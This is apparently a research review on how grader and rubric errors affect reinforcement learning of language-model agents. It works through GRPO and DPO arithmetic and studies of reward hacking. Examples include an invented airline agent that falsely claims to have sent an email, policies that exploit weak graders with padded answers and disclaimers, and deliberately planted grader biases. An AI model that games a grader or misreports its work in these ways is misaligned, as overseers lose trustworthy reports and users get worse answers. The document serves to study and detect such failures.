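The gains of 6.8 to 8.5 points are over Prometheus, a smaller model trained as a general-purpose grader. The comparison omits the obvious baseline of pairs of one success and one failure, labelled by the benchmarks' own checks, so it cannot show whether the rubric improved on outcome labels. On WebArena, the minimum for each dimension accounts for 2.6 points of the result, and task-specific rubrics beat a fixed domain template by a similar amount. A single researcher reported all of these figures.

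The same kind of filter can clean up demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. If a developer keeps every attempt that passed the outcome check, the policy will imitate B as closely as A. Requiring each demonstration to meet the fare-rules criterion removes B, but also makes the dataset smaller. The filter is less risky than a reward in one respect, because wrongly rejecting a demonstration only leaves it out of the dataset and doesn't push the policy away from good behavior.

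Filters can also keep the useful parts of failed attempts. Peng and colleagues show a failed trajectory and its test result to the model that produced it, and ask it to estimate the chance of success at key points. They interpolate between those estimates and train the agent only on stretches where the estimate rises by at least 0.05 per step. This made use of 32,536 failed trajectories, mostly for skills such as finding the right file. In 98.9% of the trajectories, the estimated chance of success rose and later fell. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimates track real progress, but a model that already knows the attempt failed might produce the same pattern regardless of how useful the steps were.

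### Training a critic

Running a large grader on every new attempt takes a lot of compute, so a developer can train a smaller model, called a critic or value model, on the grader's past verdicts. The critic learns to predict the verdict from the trajectory and can then score new attempts with less compute. Xie and colleagues' probes do this for single answers, predicting GPT-4o's verdicts from a small model's hidden states.

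The strongest evidence on choosing between agents' attempts comes from a critic trained on test results rather than rubrics. Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on trajectories from 20 earlier training experiments to predict whether an attempt would pass the tests. When this critic chose among several attempts by their agent, the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved rose from 69.7% to 73.0%, about 16 more problems. That gain is several times what the process score seems to have added during training, though making several attempts takes more compute each time someone uses the agent.

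Rubric labels make more sense for training a critic when few outcomes are known. An airline might learn whether the customer was satisfied in only a few percent of conversations, but a grader could check all of them for false claims and skipped rules. The critic could learn to recognize those behaviors from every conversation and use the few known outcomes to estimate how much each behavior matters.

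### Conduct and ritual

Rewarding conduct helps most when the training tasks rarely penalize bad conduct, such as B's shortcut. It also helps when almost every attempt fails, as in *TRCA*'s early training.

These criteria do harm when the agent can satisfy them with steps that don't help with the task. Half of the reward in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* depends on asking the user the required questions. This works because Lyu and colleagues deliberately hid information that only the user could supply. If an airline customer has already given the new date, a criterion that requires the agent to ask for it rewards a pointless question. *Orchard* has some protection against this problem because its grader also checks whether the agent's tests could tell a correct fix from a wrong one, so writing a test that always passes shouldn't earn the agent much.

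Longer attempts can be a sign of ritual, but DRACO's training made its agent's attempts shorter. On AppWorld's standard test, the agent averaged 14.7 turns, compared with 18.7 before training and 17.4 after training on outcome reward. It could still have learned short rituals, such as opening the fare rules and ignoring them, which would take only one turn.

If a program can check the final state, a developer may be able to change the tasks to avoid having to reward conduct. Suppose a fifth of the airline customers have fares that forbid the change, and the check requires their bookings to stay unchanged. An agent that always skips the rules passes at most 80% of the tasks, and so does an agent that opens the rules but ignores them. The database check therefore rewards using the rules, but not merely opening them.

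This approach needs enough tasks of the right kind, and it can't cover everything that matters. For example, checking the database still doesn't show whether the agent's last message was true. To check that, the developer could ask the agent to end each attempt by filling in a short form that states whether it moved the booking and sent the email, and a program could compare the answers with the records.

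## How one wrong label changes a training update

If a grader marks rollout C's false claim about the email as true, C's score rises from 0.625 to 1.0, while the other three rollouts keep their correct scores. The figures below are calculated from an invented airline task.

### The airline group under GRPO

The mistake raises the group's mean score from 0.69 to 0.78 and its standard deviation from 0.23 to 0.26, so it changes all four advantages.

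| Rollout | Correct score | Advantage | Score after the mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | +1.39 | 1.00 | +0.86 |
| B | 0.75 | +0.28 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.625 | −0.28 | 1.00 | +0.86 |
| D | 0.375 | −1.39 | 0.375 | −1.59 |

The update now reinforces C as strongly as A, which makes the false claim more probable. The grader scored B correctly, but the average has risen above B's score, so training also discourages B, including the email it really sent.

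The next table shows the net push on each behavior, again assuming that the rollouts have about equal weight.

| Behavior | Rollouts | Correct scores | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the email | A, B | +1.66 | +0.73 |
| Ends with a true message | A, B, D | +0.28 | −0.86 |
| Ends with a false claim | C | −0.28 | +0.86 |
| Reads the fare rules | A, C, D | −0.28 | +0.12 |

The last row improves by accident, because the mistake pushes B, which skipped the rules, below average. A developer who monitored only how often the agent read the rules might therefore think the grader was working well.

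### The same mistake in preference pairs

Four rollouts make six pairs. The table shows the gap between the two scores in each pair, with a negative number where the mistake reverses their order.

| Pair | Correct gap | Gap after the mistake | Effect on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| A over C | 0.375 | 0 | Tie, so the pair disappears |
| A over D | 0.625 | 0.625 | None |
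| B over C | 0.125 | −0.25 | Flipped: C becomes the chosen trajectory |
| B over D | 0.375 | 0.375 | None |
| C over D | 0.25 | 0.625 | Same order, but the gap looks much wider |

One of the five remaining pairs has the wrong label. The missing pair, A over C, also matters because it was the only one that isolated the difference between sending the email and lying about it.

A filter that keeps only pairs with a wide score gap, say at least 0.3, removes the flipped pair but doesn't fully protect the dataset. With correct scores, it would keep A over C, A over D and B over D, but the mistake makes it keep C over D instead of A over C. The dataset loses a pair that trains the agent not to lie about the email and gains one favoring a false claim over an honest admission of failure. C over D passes the filter because its gap is wide, and most of that gap comes from the mistake.

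Flipped pairs gain influence as the policy improves, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels. Suppose B is the better trajectory and the policy prefers it by 2, measured as $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-probability gaps. A correct label then gets an update weight of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, and a flipped one gets $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. If 10% of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, the correct and flipped updates cancel once the policy gives the correct order a probability of 90%, and further training on the same mixture won't raise it.

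### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

Some grading errors have no effect on GRPO. Suppose a grader gives every rollout in a group the same undeserved bonus $c$. The group's mean also rises by $c$, so the bonus drops out:

$$(r_i+c)-\mathrm{mean}(r_1+c,\dots,r_G+c)=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The standard deviation and the advantages stay the same. The bonus also cancels in a preference pair, which depends only on the difference between two scores. But if a developer selects demonstrations with a fixed pass mark, the bonus can lift a poor rollout over it.

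A grader can give every rollout the same verdict without making the same error on each one. Suppose it can't find the mail log and marks the email criterion unmet for all four airline rollouts. This verdict is wrong for A and B but right for C and D. The advantages become +1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and −1.34, which puts C above B. Marking the criterion met for all four would produce the same advantages. In both cases the criterion no longer affects training, so the agent gets no credit for sending the email.

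GRPO's normalization entirely cancels an obvious correction to the reward in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a 0-or-1 reward from an unreliable checker, subtracts the checker's false-credit rate $\rho_0$, and divides by $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, where $\rho_1$ is the false-rejection rate. If the two rates are right, the result equals the true reward on average. The paper therefore skips GRPO's normalization and uses the corrected values directly in the update.

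GRPO exaggerates small score differences, even when a grading error is their only cause. Suppose all four airline rollouts deserve full marks, but the grader wrongly decides that one rollout's final message is false. The scores are then 1, 1, 1 and 0.875. With correct grading, every advantage would be zero and the group would cause no update. The error gives three rollouts an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73, so training discourages a perfect attempt more strongly than it discouraged D in the correctly graded group.

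The size of the deduction makes almost no difference. If one rollout in a group of $G$ scores lower than the rest and the others are equal, its advantage is always

$$-\sqrt{G-1}$$

apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. In a group of eight, that is −2.65, whether the grader took off half the points or a thousandth of them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors and their effects, mention a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. In the four-rollout example, this would reduce the advantages to +0.03 and −0.09.

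Groups that contain only perfect rollouts become more common as the policy improves. Suppose the policy produces a perfect rollout 95% of the time, and the grader wrongly marks down 5% of the perfect ones. About 66% of groups of eight will contain only perfect rollouts, and the grader will mark down at least one rollout in about a third of those. If the grader also catches every real flaw, about 40% of the groups that cause any update do so only because of a grading mistake. When the policy was perfect only half the time, almost no groups contained only perfect rollouts.

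### Random errors and the sign of J

The mistake about C depended on what C wrote. Other errors are closer to random. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if nothing about the task or the attempt, other than whether the attempt was good, affects the chance of a mistake.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO when every attempt is either good or bad and earns 1 or 0. They summarize a grader with a single number, $J$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of good attempts that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad attempts that it accepts:

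$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}=1-\text{false rejection rate}-\text{false credit rate}$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that accepts bad attempts more often than good ones. The measured error rates of Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash, the banking grader from an earlier section, give a $J$ of about 0.79.

Good attempts earn an average reward equal to the true-positive rate, and bad ones earn an average equal to the false-positive rate. Subtracting the group's mean leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged, and GRPO then divides it by the standard deviation $\sigma$. The average advantage of good attempts therefore exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma$. If $p$ is the probability that the policy makes a bad attempt, training changes it at the rate

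$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each update. Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Bad attempts become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative. A smaller positive $J$ slows learning, but the policy should still reach the same endpoint. Rad and colleagues describe this as noise changing the rate of learning and not its fate.

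An experiment tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test results at chosen rates. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five training runs.

| $J$ | False credit | False rejection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
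| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. Each run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy rewards lead to the same endpoint.

False credit did more damage than false rejection at the same $J$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ explains this better than Rad and colleagues' result about how quickly the last bad attempts disappear. They say that result agrees with the finding, but it predicts faster progress when there are no false rejections, and the run without them did worse. When only 12.8% of attempts are good, false credit adds many undeserved rewards to the groups, which makes $\sigma$ large. Their formula gives a difference in advantage of 0.68 for the run with false credit and 1.56 for the run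 with false rejections. For a policy that succeeds 87.2% of the time, the two numbers swap. False credit should therefore slow learning more than false rejection on hard tasks and less on easy ones.

The theory has other limits. With a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the policy settles at a point that depends on $J$, so noise can lower final accuracy even after very long training. Gupta and Joshi also report large differences between models. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that noise level ($J = 0.4$).

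With a rubric, random grading errors can also change the relative weights of the criteria, which can't happen with a single pass-or-fail reward. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$ and its own $J_i$, meeting it raises the average score by $J_i w_i$ (before dividing by the total weight), so the criteria that are hardest to grade lose the largest share of their weight. Suppose the airline raises the weight of a true final message to 4, so that D, the honest failure, beats C by 6 points to 5. If the grader credits 70% of true messages and 30% of false ones, $J$ for that criterion is 0.4. D now averages 4.8 points and C averages 6.2, so training prefers C even though every criterion has a positive $J$.

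### Training on a leaky test suite

Real graders often repeat the same mistake each time they grade the same attempt. Zhang (2026, not the Zhang who wrote the survey on credit assignment) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* with MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, so some wrong programs pass, and a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

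Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the additional tests in the other. Both sets used the same tasks, settings and five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before collecting the results.

Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. On tasks outside the training set, the model trained with the additional tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The leaky original tests made training look more successful without clearly making the model worse. But the data can't rule out a loss of 0.7 points. That would be a substantial part of the benefit, since training improved the models by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the test set.

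This mostly agrees with the theory. The original tests still separated right from wrong programs on average, so $J$ was positive, and false passes didn't take over. But they didn't disappear, and their share of rewarded attempts stayed flat for two of the three models and fell slightly for the third. In 800-step runs with two of the models, the share showed no growth, although the evidence for one of them was too weak to rule out a moderate rise.

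The errors were also concentrated in certain tasks, which the average does not show. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and flagged tasks where some passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the additional tests. Where false and genuine passes appeared together, they got the same advantage, so the reward did not favor the genuine ones.

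Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes from the main model and found that about 48% were faulty programs. The rest had other causes, such as defects in the additional tests. The faulty programs also had little in common that the policy could learn to repeat. On the task that kept yielding the most of them, all 55 were different programs, and the untrained models made the same kinds of error.

Errors with a simple trigger can have very different effects from errors without one. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker for arithmetic answers also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". Success fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. A grader that accepts false claims about emails has this kind of trigger, because the model can end any rollout with the same sentence.

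### Correcting for flipped pairs

Preference training has its own correction for random errors. *Provably Robust DPO* introduced it for data in which each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round. Let $\ell$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labeled, and $\ell'$ the loss with the label reversed. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) removes the effect of the flips on average, which the following combination does:

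$$\ell_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why it works, let $\ell_{\text{true}}$ be the loss with the correct label and $\ell_{\text{false}}$ the loss with the wrong one. On average, $\ell$ equals $(1-\varepsilon)\ell_{\text{true}}+\varepsilon\ell_{\text{false}}$, and $\ell'$ is the same with the two losses swapped. The $\ell_{\text{false}}$ terms in the numerator cancel, leaving $(1-2\varepsilon)\ell_{\text{true}}$, so dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $\ell_{\text{true}}$. The denominator equals $J$ for a grader whose false credit and false rejection rates are both $\varepsilon$.

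The correction becomes unstable as the labels approach coin flips.

| Flip rate $\varepsilon$ | Multiplier on $\ell$ | Multiplier on $\ell'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 |
| 50% | Undefined | Undefined |

At a 49% error rate, 1,000 labels on similar pairs will include 510 correct ones on average, but that number typically varies by about 16. Roughly a quarter of the time, most of the labels will be wrong, and the correction will amplify the wrong signal. At a 50% error rate, the labels contain no information about the right order, so no formula can recover it from them.

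Developers want a correction because experiments show that flipped labels hurt training even at lower flip rates. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares models trained on randomly flipped labels with a model trained by DPO on clean labels. The models trained with plain DPO on flipped labels won 45.9% of these comparisons at a flip rate of 10% and 34.5% at 30%. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped labels in a set of safety preferences and found that the robust loss slowed the decline, as did label smoothing, a simpler method that trains on a mixture of both possible labels. Performance still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates with either method.

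*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* instead gives less weight to pairs that seem unreliable. Its win rate rose from 53.4% to 55.1% as the share of flipped labels increased from 10% to 30%. More flipped labels shouldn't improve the model, so some of this gain over clean-label DPO probably comes from something other than correcting for them.

### When flips follow a pattern

All these corrections become less dependable when the errors have a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They flipped some labels at random in one test, and in another they flipped labels according to answer length, so that shorter answers looked better. They measured how often the trained model ranked unseen pairs correctly.

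Cho and colleagues' comparison included Dr. DPO, a method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) that adjusts how much each pair counts to limit the damage from flipped labels. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped based on length, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. Cho and colleagues' own method declined more gradually and stayed ahead, but the comparison may not be neutral because they were testing their own method.

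Wrong labels that follow a pattern can be harder to detect than random ones. Suppose the better trajectory is the longer one in 30% of pairs, and a grader gets exactly those pairs wrong. The shorter trajectory then wins every pair. A policy that learns "shorter is better" fits all the labels, and nothing in the data shows that 30% are wrong. If the same number of flips were random, no simple rule would fit every label, and the correct ranking would still fit 70% of them. A method that gives less weight to pairs that don't fit the rest can find random flips. But if the grader had labeled a few of the longer-is-better pairs correctly, the method might give less weight to those correct labels.

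### Why more data doesn't fix a rubric

Rubric errors usually repeat because their causes stay the same from one attempt to the next. If a rubric doesn't mention the fare rules, every rollout like B gets full marks. If a grader can't see the mail log, it can't check claims about emails and may accept every false one. An ambiguous criterion can also lead a model to misread it the same way each time, and a developer who reuses the wording across thousands of tasks spreads the mistake to all of them.

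Suppose a developer averages $n$ independent gradings of the same attempt. If each has a consistent bias $b$ and a random error with variance $v$, the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2+\frac{v}{n}$$

More gradings reduce the second term but leave $b^2$ unchanged. A majority vote can make things worse when the gradings share a mistake. If a grader makes random mistakes 20% of the time, a vote among five independent gradings is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the grader accepts claims like C's 80% of the time, the vote accepts them about 94% of the time. Using different models may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much independent information as two.

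Collecting more trajectories also doesn't correct for a grader that accepts false claims. Random errors push training in different directions and tend to average out, but this grader rewards the same behavior whenever it appears, so more data gives the policy more examples of false claims earning credit.

A high $J$ doesn't rule out errors that the policy can learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak grader of medical rubrics gave false credit on 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones, judged against a panel of stronger models. On science rubrics the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. These rates give $J$ values of 0.83 and 0.76, which would mean only slower learning if the errors were random. They don't show whether the false credit goes to scattered mistakes or to something the policy can learn to repeat, which makes a large difference over a long training run.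 Most of the evidence on this comes from mathematics, code and single written answers. Gupta and Joshi searched work up to September 2026 and found audits of the graders used for agents, but no study of how those graders' errors affect training.

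## What a policy learns from a faulty rubric over a long training run

Checking a grader before training measures its error rate only on the attempts the policy makes at that point, and training changes those attempts. Suppose the airline agent falsely claims to have sent the email in 1% of its attempts, and the grader accepts 80% of these claims. The grader gives false credit in only 0.8% of attempts, and a reviewer who reads 200 attempts has a 13% chance of seeing no false claim at all. But each accepted claim earns a reward, so training makes the claims more common. If every update multiplies their odds by 1.05, they appear in half of all attempts after about 94 updates, and the same grader then gives false credit in 40% of attempts.

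More generally, let $b$ stand for one kind of bad attempt, $\pi_t(b)$ for its share of all attempts at training step $t$, and $a(b)$ for the chance that the grader accepts it. The share of attempts that earn false credit is

$$e_t=\sum_b \pi_t(b)\,a(b)$$

A check before training estimates $e_0$. Training tends to increase the share of kinds with a high $a(b)$, so $e_t$ can rise even if every $a(b)$ stays fixed.

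A policy learns to exploit a fault only if it first comes across the fault and is then rewarded for it reliably. Gupta and Joshi describe variations on the arithmetic checker that rewarded wrong answers containing "python". When the trigger was an opening "Certainly" instead, success stalled at 64.3% but didn't collapse. When a trigger earned the reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Chance also affects whether a run collapses. In another study they cover, 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no grader of mathematics answers collapsed, mostly into empty answers that took hold within about 170 steps.

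### A weak grader and a strong one

Scale AI ran the most detailed study of this process with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write answers to medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but supplied no reward. Any gap between the training grader's score and the panel's therefore comes from the graders, not the rubric.

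Before training, they compared each grader with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria. The rest were the 10.3% false credits and 6.8% false rejections that Gupta and Joshi cite, so these figures are shares of all verdicts. The $J$ values of 0.83 in medicine and 0.76 in science are too high because they treat such shares as rates among the unmet and met criteria. The panel's scores suggest that the untrained model met about 30% of the criteria. If so, GPT-4o-mini gave false credit on about 15% of the unmet medical criteria and rejected about 23% of the met ones, and $J$ was about 0.62 in medicine and 0.57 in science.

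To follow the errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) 25 training steps apart and looked at the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,n_{ik}^{(t)}\,u_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,n_{ik}^{(t)}}$$

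Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for question $i$. The indicator $n_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $u_{ik}^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

Suppose the airline agent behaves like D at one checkpoint and like C at the next, and the grader accepts C's claim about the email. The new credits are the booking, with weight 3, and the email, with weight 2. The panel confirms the booking and rejects the email, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%. The rate leaves out the criterion about a true final message because the grader credited it at both checkpoints, even though the message is false at the second. It also leaves out any false credit on which the panel disagrees, so it is a cautious measure.

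The third column below estimates what the errors measured before training would predict, assuming again that the model met 30% of the criteria.

| Grader and field | False credit before training, share of all verdicts | The same, share of credited criteria | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | About 31% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | About 44% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
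| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | About 15% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | About 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The strong grader's rates stayed fairly close to the estimate. The weak grader's rates started above it and kept rising, so the check before training was much too favorable.

The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's reward was false. Once real progress stops, many new credits probably come from criteria that the grader judges inconsistently from one answer to the next. The panel's scores show that the policy improved a good deal under the weak grader before the reward became misleading. In medicine, the panel's scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end.

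Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics. The score of the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing a quarter of the gain, but their scores give 19%.) The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. Larger policies had the same problem. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger models higher scores overall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), another study of medical and science rubrics, also found policies that learned to satisfy the training grader without writing better answers, as judged by a stronger grader.

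The evidence about the strong grader is less clear because the panel also consists of language models. Mahmoud and colleagues tested all the graders on about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each field. The panel members had a macro-F1 between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had about 80, and GPT-4o-mini had 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Since the strong grader was about as accurate as the panel, some of its 15% to 28% may be disagreement between equally good graders instead of exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. Half of the runs in the mathematics study collapsed, so a repeat could give quite different results, though the same rise at three model sizes is reassuring.

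### What the grader wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the grader had made each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The airline examples are invented.

| Kind of false credit | Share | How it could look in the airline task |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The email must state the new date and the fare difference, and it states only the date |
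| The grader infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | The agent must tell the customer about the change fee, and "everything is settled" earns the credit |
| The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required point | 29.4% | The agent must cite the rule for this ticket, and it cites the rule for refunds |

The grader's most common mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was crediting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. It did this despite instructions to fail any criterion the answer didn't fully meet. Splitting such criteria would remove some of these mistakes.

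The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy wrote more answers that came close to what a criterion required, rather than repeating a single trick. Part of the similarity could come from the method, though, since the same model described every mistake and had to leave out the subject matter.

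### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Asking three frontier models to grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write $K=10$ answers to each of $M=300$ questions. Then they calculate how probable the policy would have found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

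$$\Gamma_t=\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i,j}\big[\ell_t(y_{ij}\mid x_i)-\ell_t(y_{ij}\mid x_i,C_i)\big]$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to question $x_i$, $C_i$ is the rubric, and $\ell_t$ is the average log-probability per token at training step $t$. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its context. If the average is −1.5 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.6. If training raises the first average to −1.2 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.3. The policy has then become more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with the rubric.

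Those answers make a good target. The untrained model could satisfy most of the criteria when its instructions included the rubric, scoring 0.75 in medicine by the panel's grading. That is about twice the best score reinforcement learning achieved without the rubric in the instructions.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem. In the medical runs with the weak grader, using the gap to decide when to stop would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points using the training reward. Stopping on time would therefore have improved the score only modestly in these runs, though it would also have saved compute.

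The gap can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because the target answers follow whatever the rubric requires. In the run with the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the rubric itself turned out to be the problem.

### Following the rubric to a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with those of the untrained model on 500 questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

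| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger grader reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In a similar comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

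The rubrics help explain what happened. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by type. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For the other group, it fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

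A weighted sum gives the same credit for meeting a criterion however hard it is, so a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can add as much to the score as a reminder to drink water. Training therefore gives a policy that can already write the reminder little incentive to get better at making the decision (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026).

Presence-heavy rubrics could plausibly have caused the decline, but this is unproven because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different balance of criteria. They found that, among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but meeting more presence criteria was not correlated with the proportion of claims that were false (−0.01). The longer answers seem to contain more mistakes mainly because they contain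 more claims.

The judges without rubrics weren't neutral about length either. They were instructed to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. A patient might still prefer the more complete answer. The conflict was also much weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the judges' overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. In HealthBench's rubrics, 22.5% of the weight goes to correctness and to things an answer should avoid.

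The airline rubric has a similar imbalance. Seven of its eight points reward something the agent does or achieves, and only one depends on the message being true. It doesn't penalize an agent for sending three confirmation emails or changing the customer's seat along the way. For an agent, the equivalent of a bloated answer would be a trajectory full of unnecessary actions, some of which might be hard to undo. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this, because all their tasks asked for single written answers.

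### Planting a bias to see who finds it

In ordinary training, a grader has many faults at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted faults deliberately. In their training environment, CHERRL, one grader scores the answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer has a chosen feature. The four features are particular words, a warm closing phrase, a fixed three-part format, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers can track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

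Qwen3-4B was trained with each bonus on two kinds of task, instruction following and medical conversations. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. It didn't learn the closing phrases in instruction following or the format in medical conversations, perhaps because it rarely produced them there by chance.

The next table shows when exploitation began, which Wang and colleagues defined as the first step at which the bonus had made the two scores diverge and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds that a successful answer shows the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

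| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

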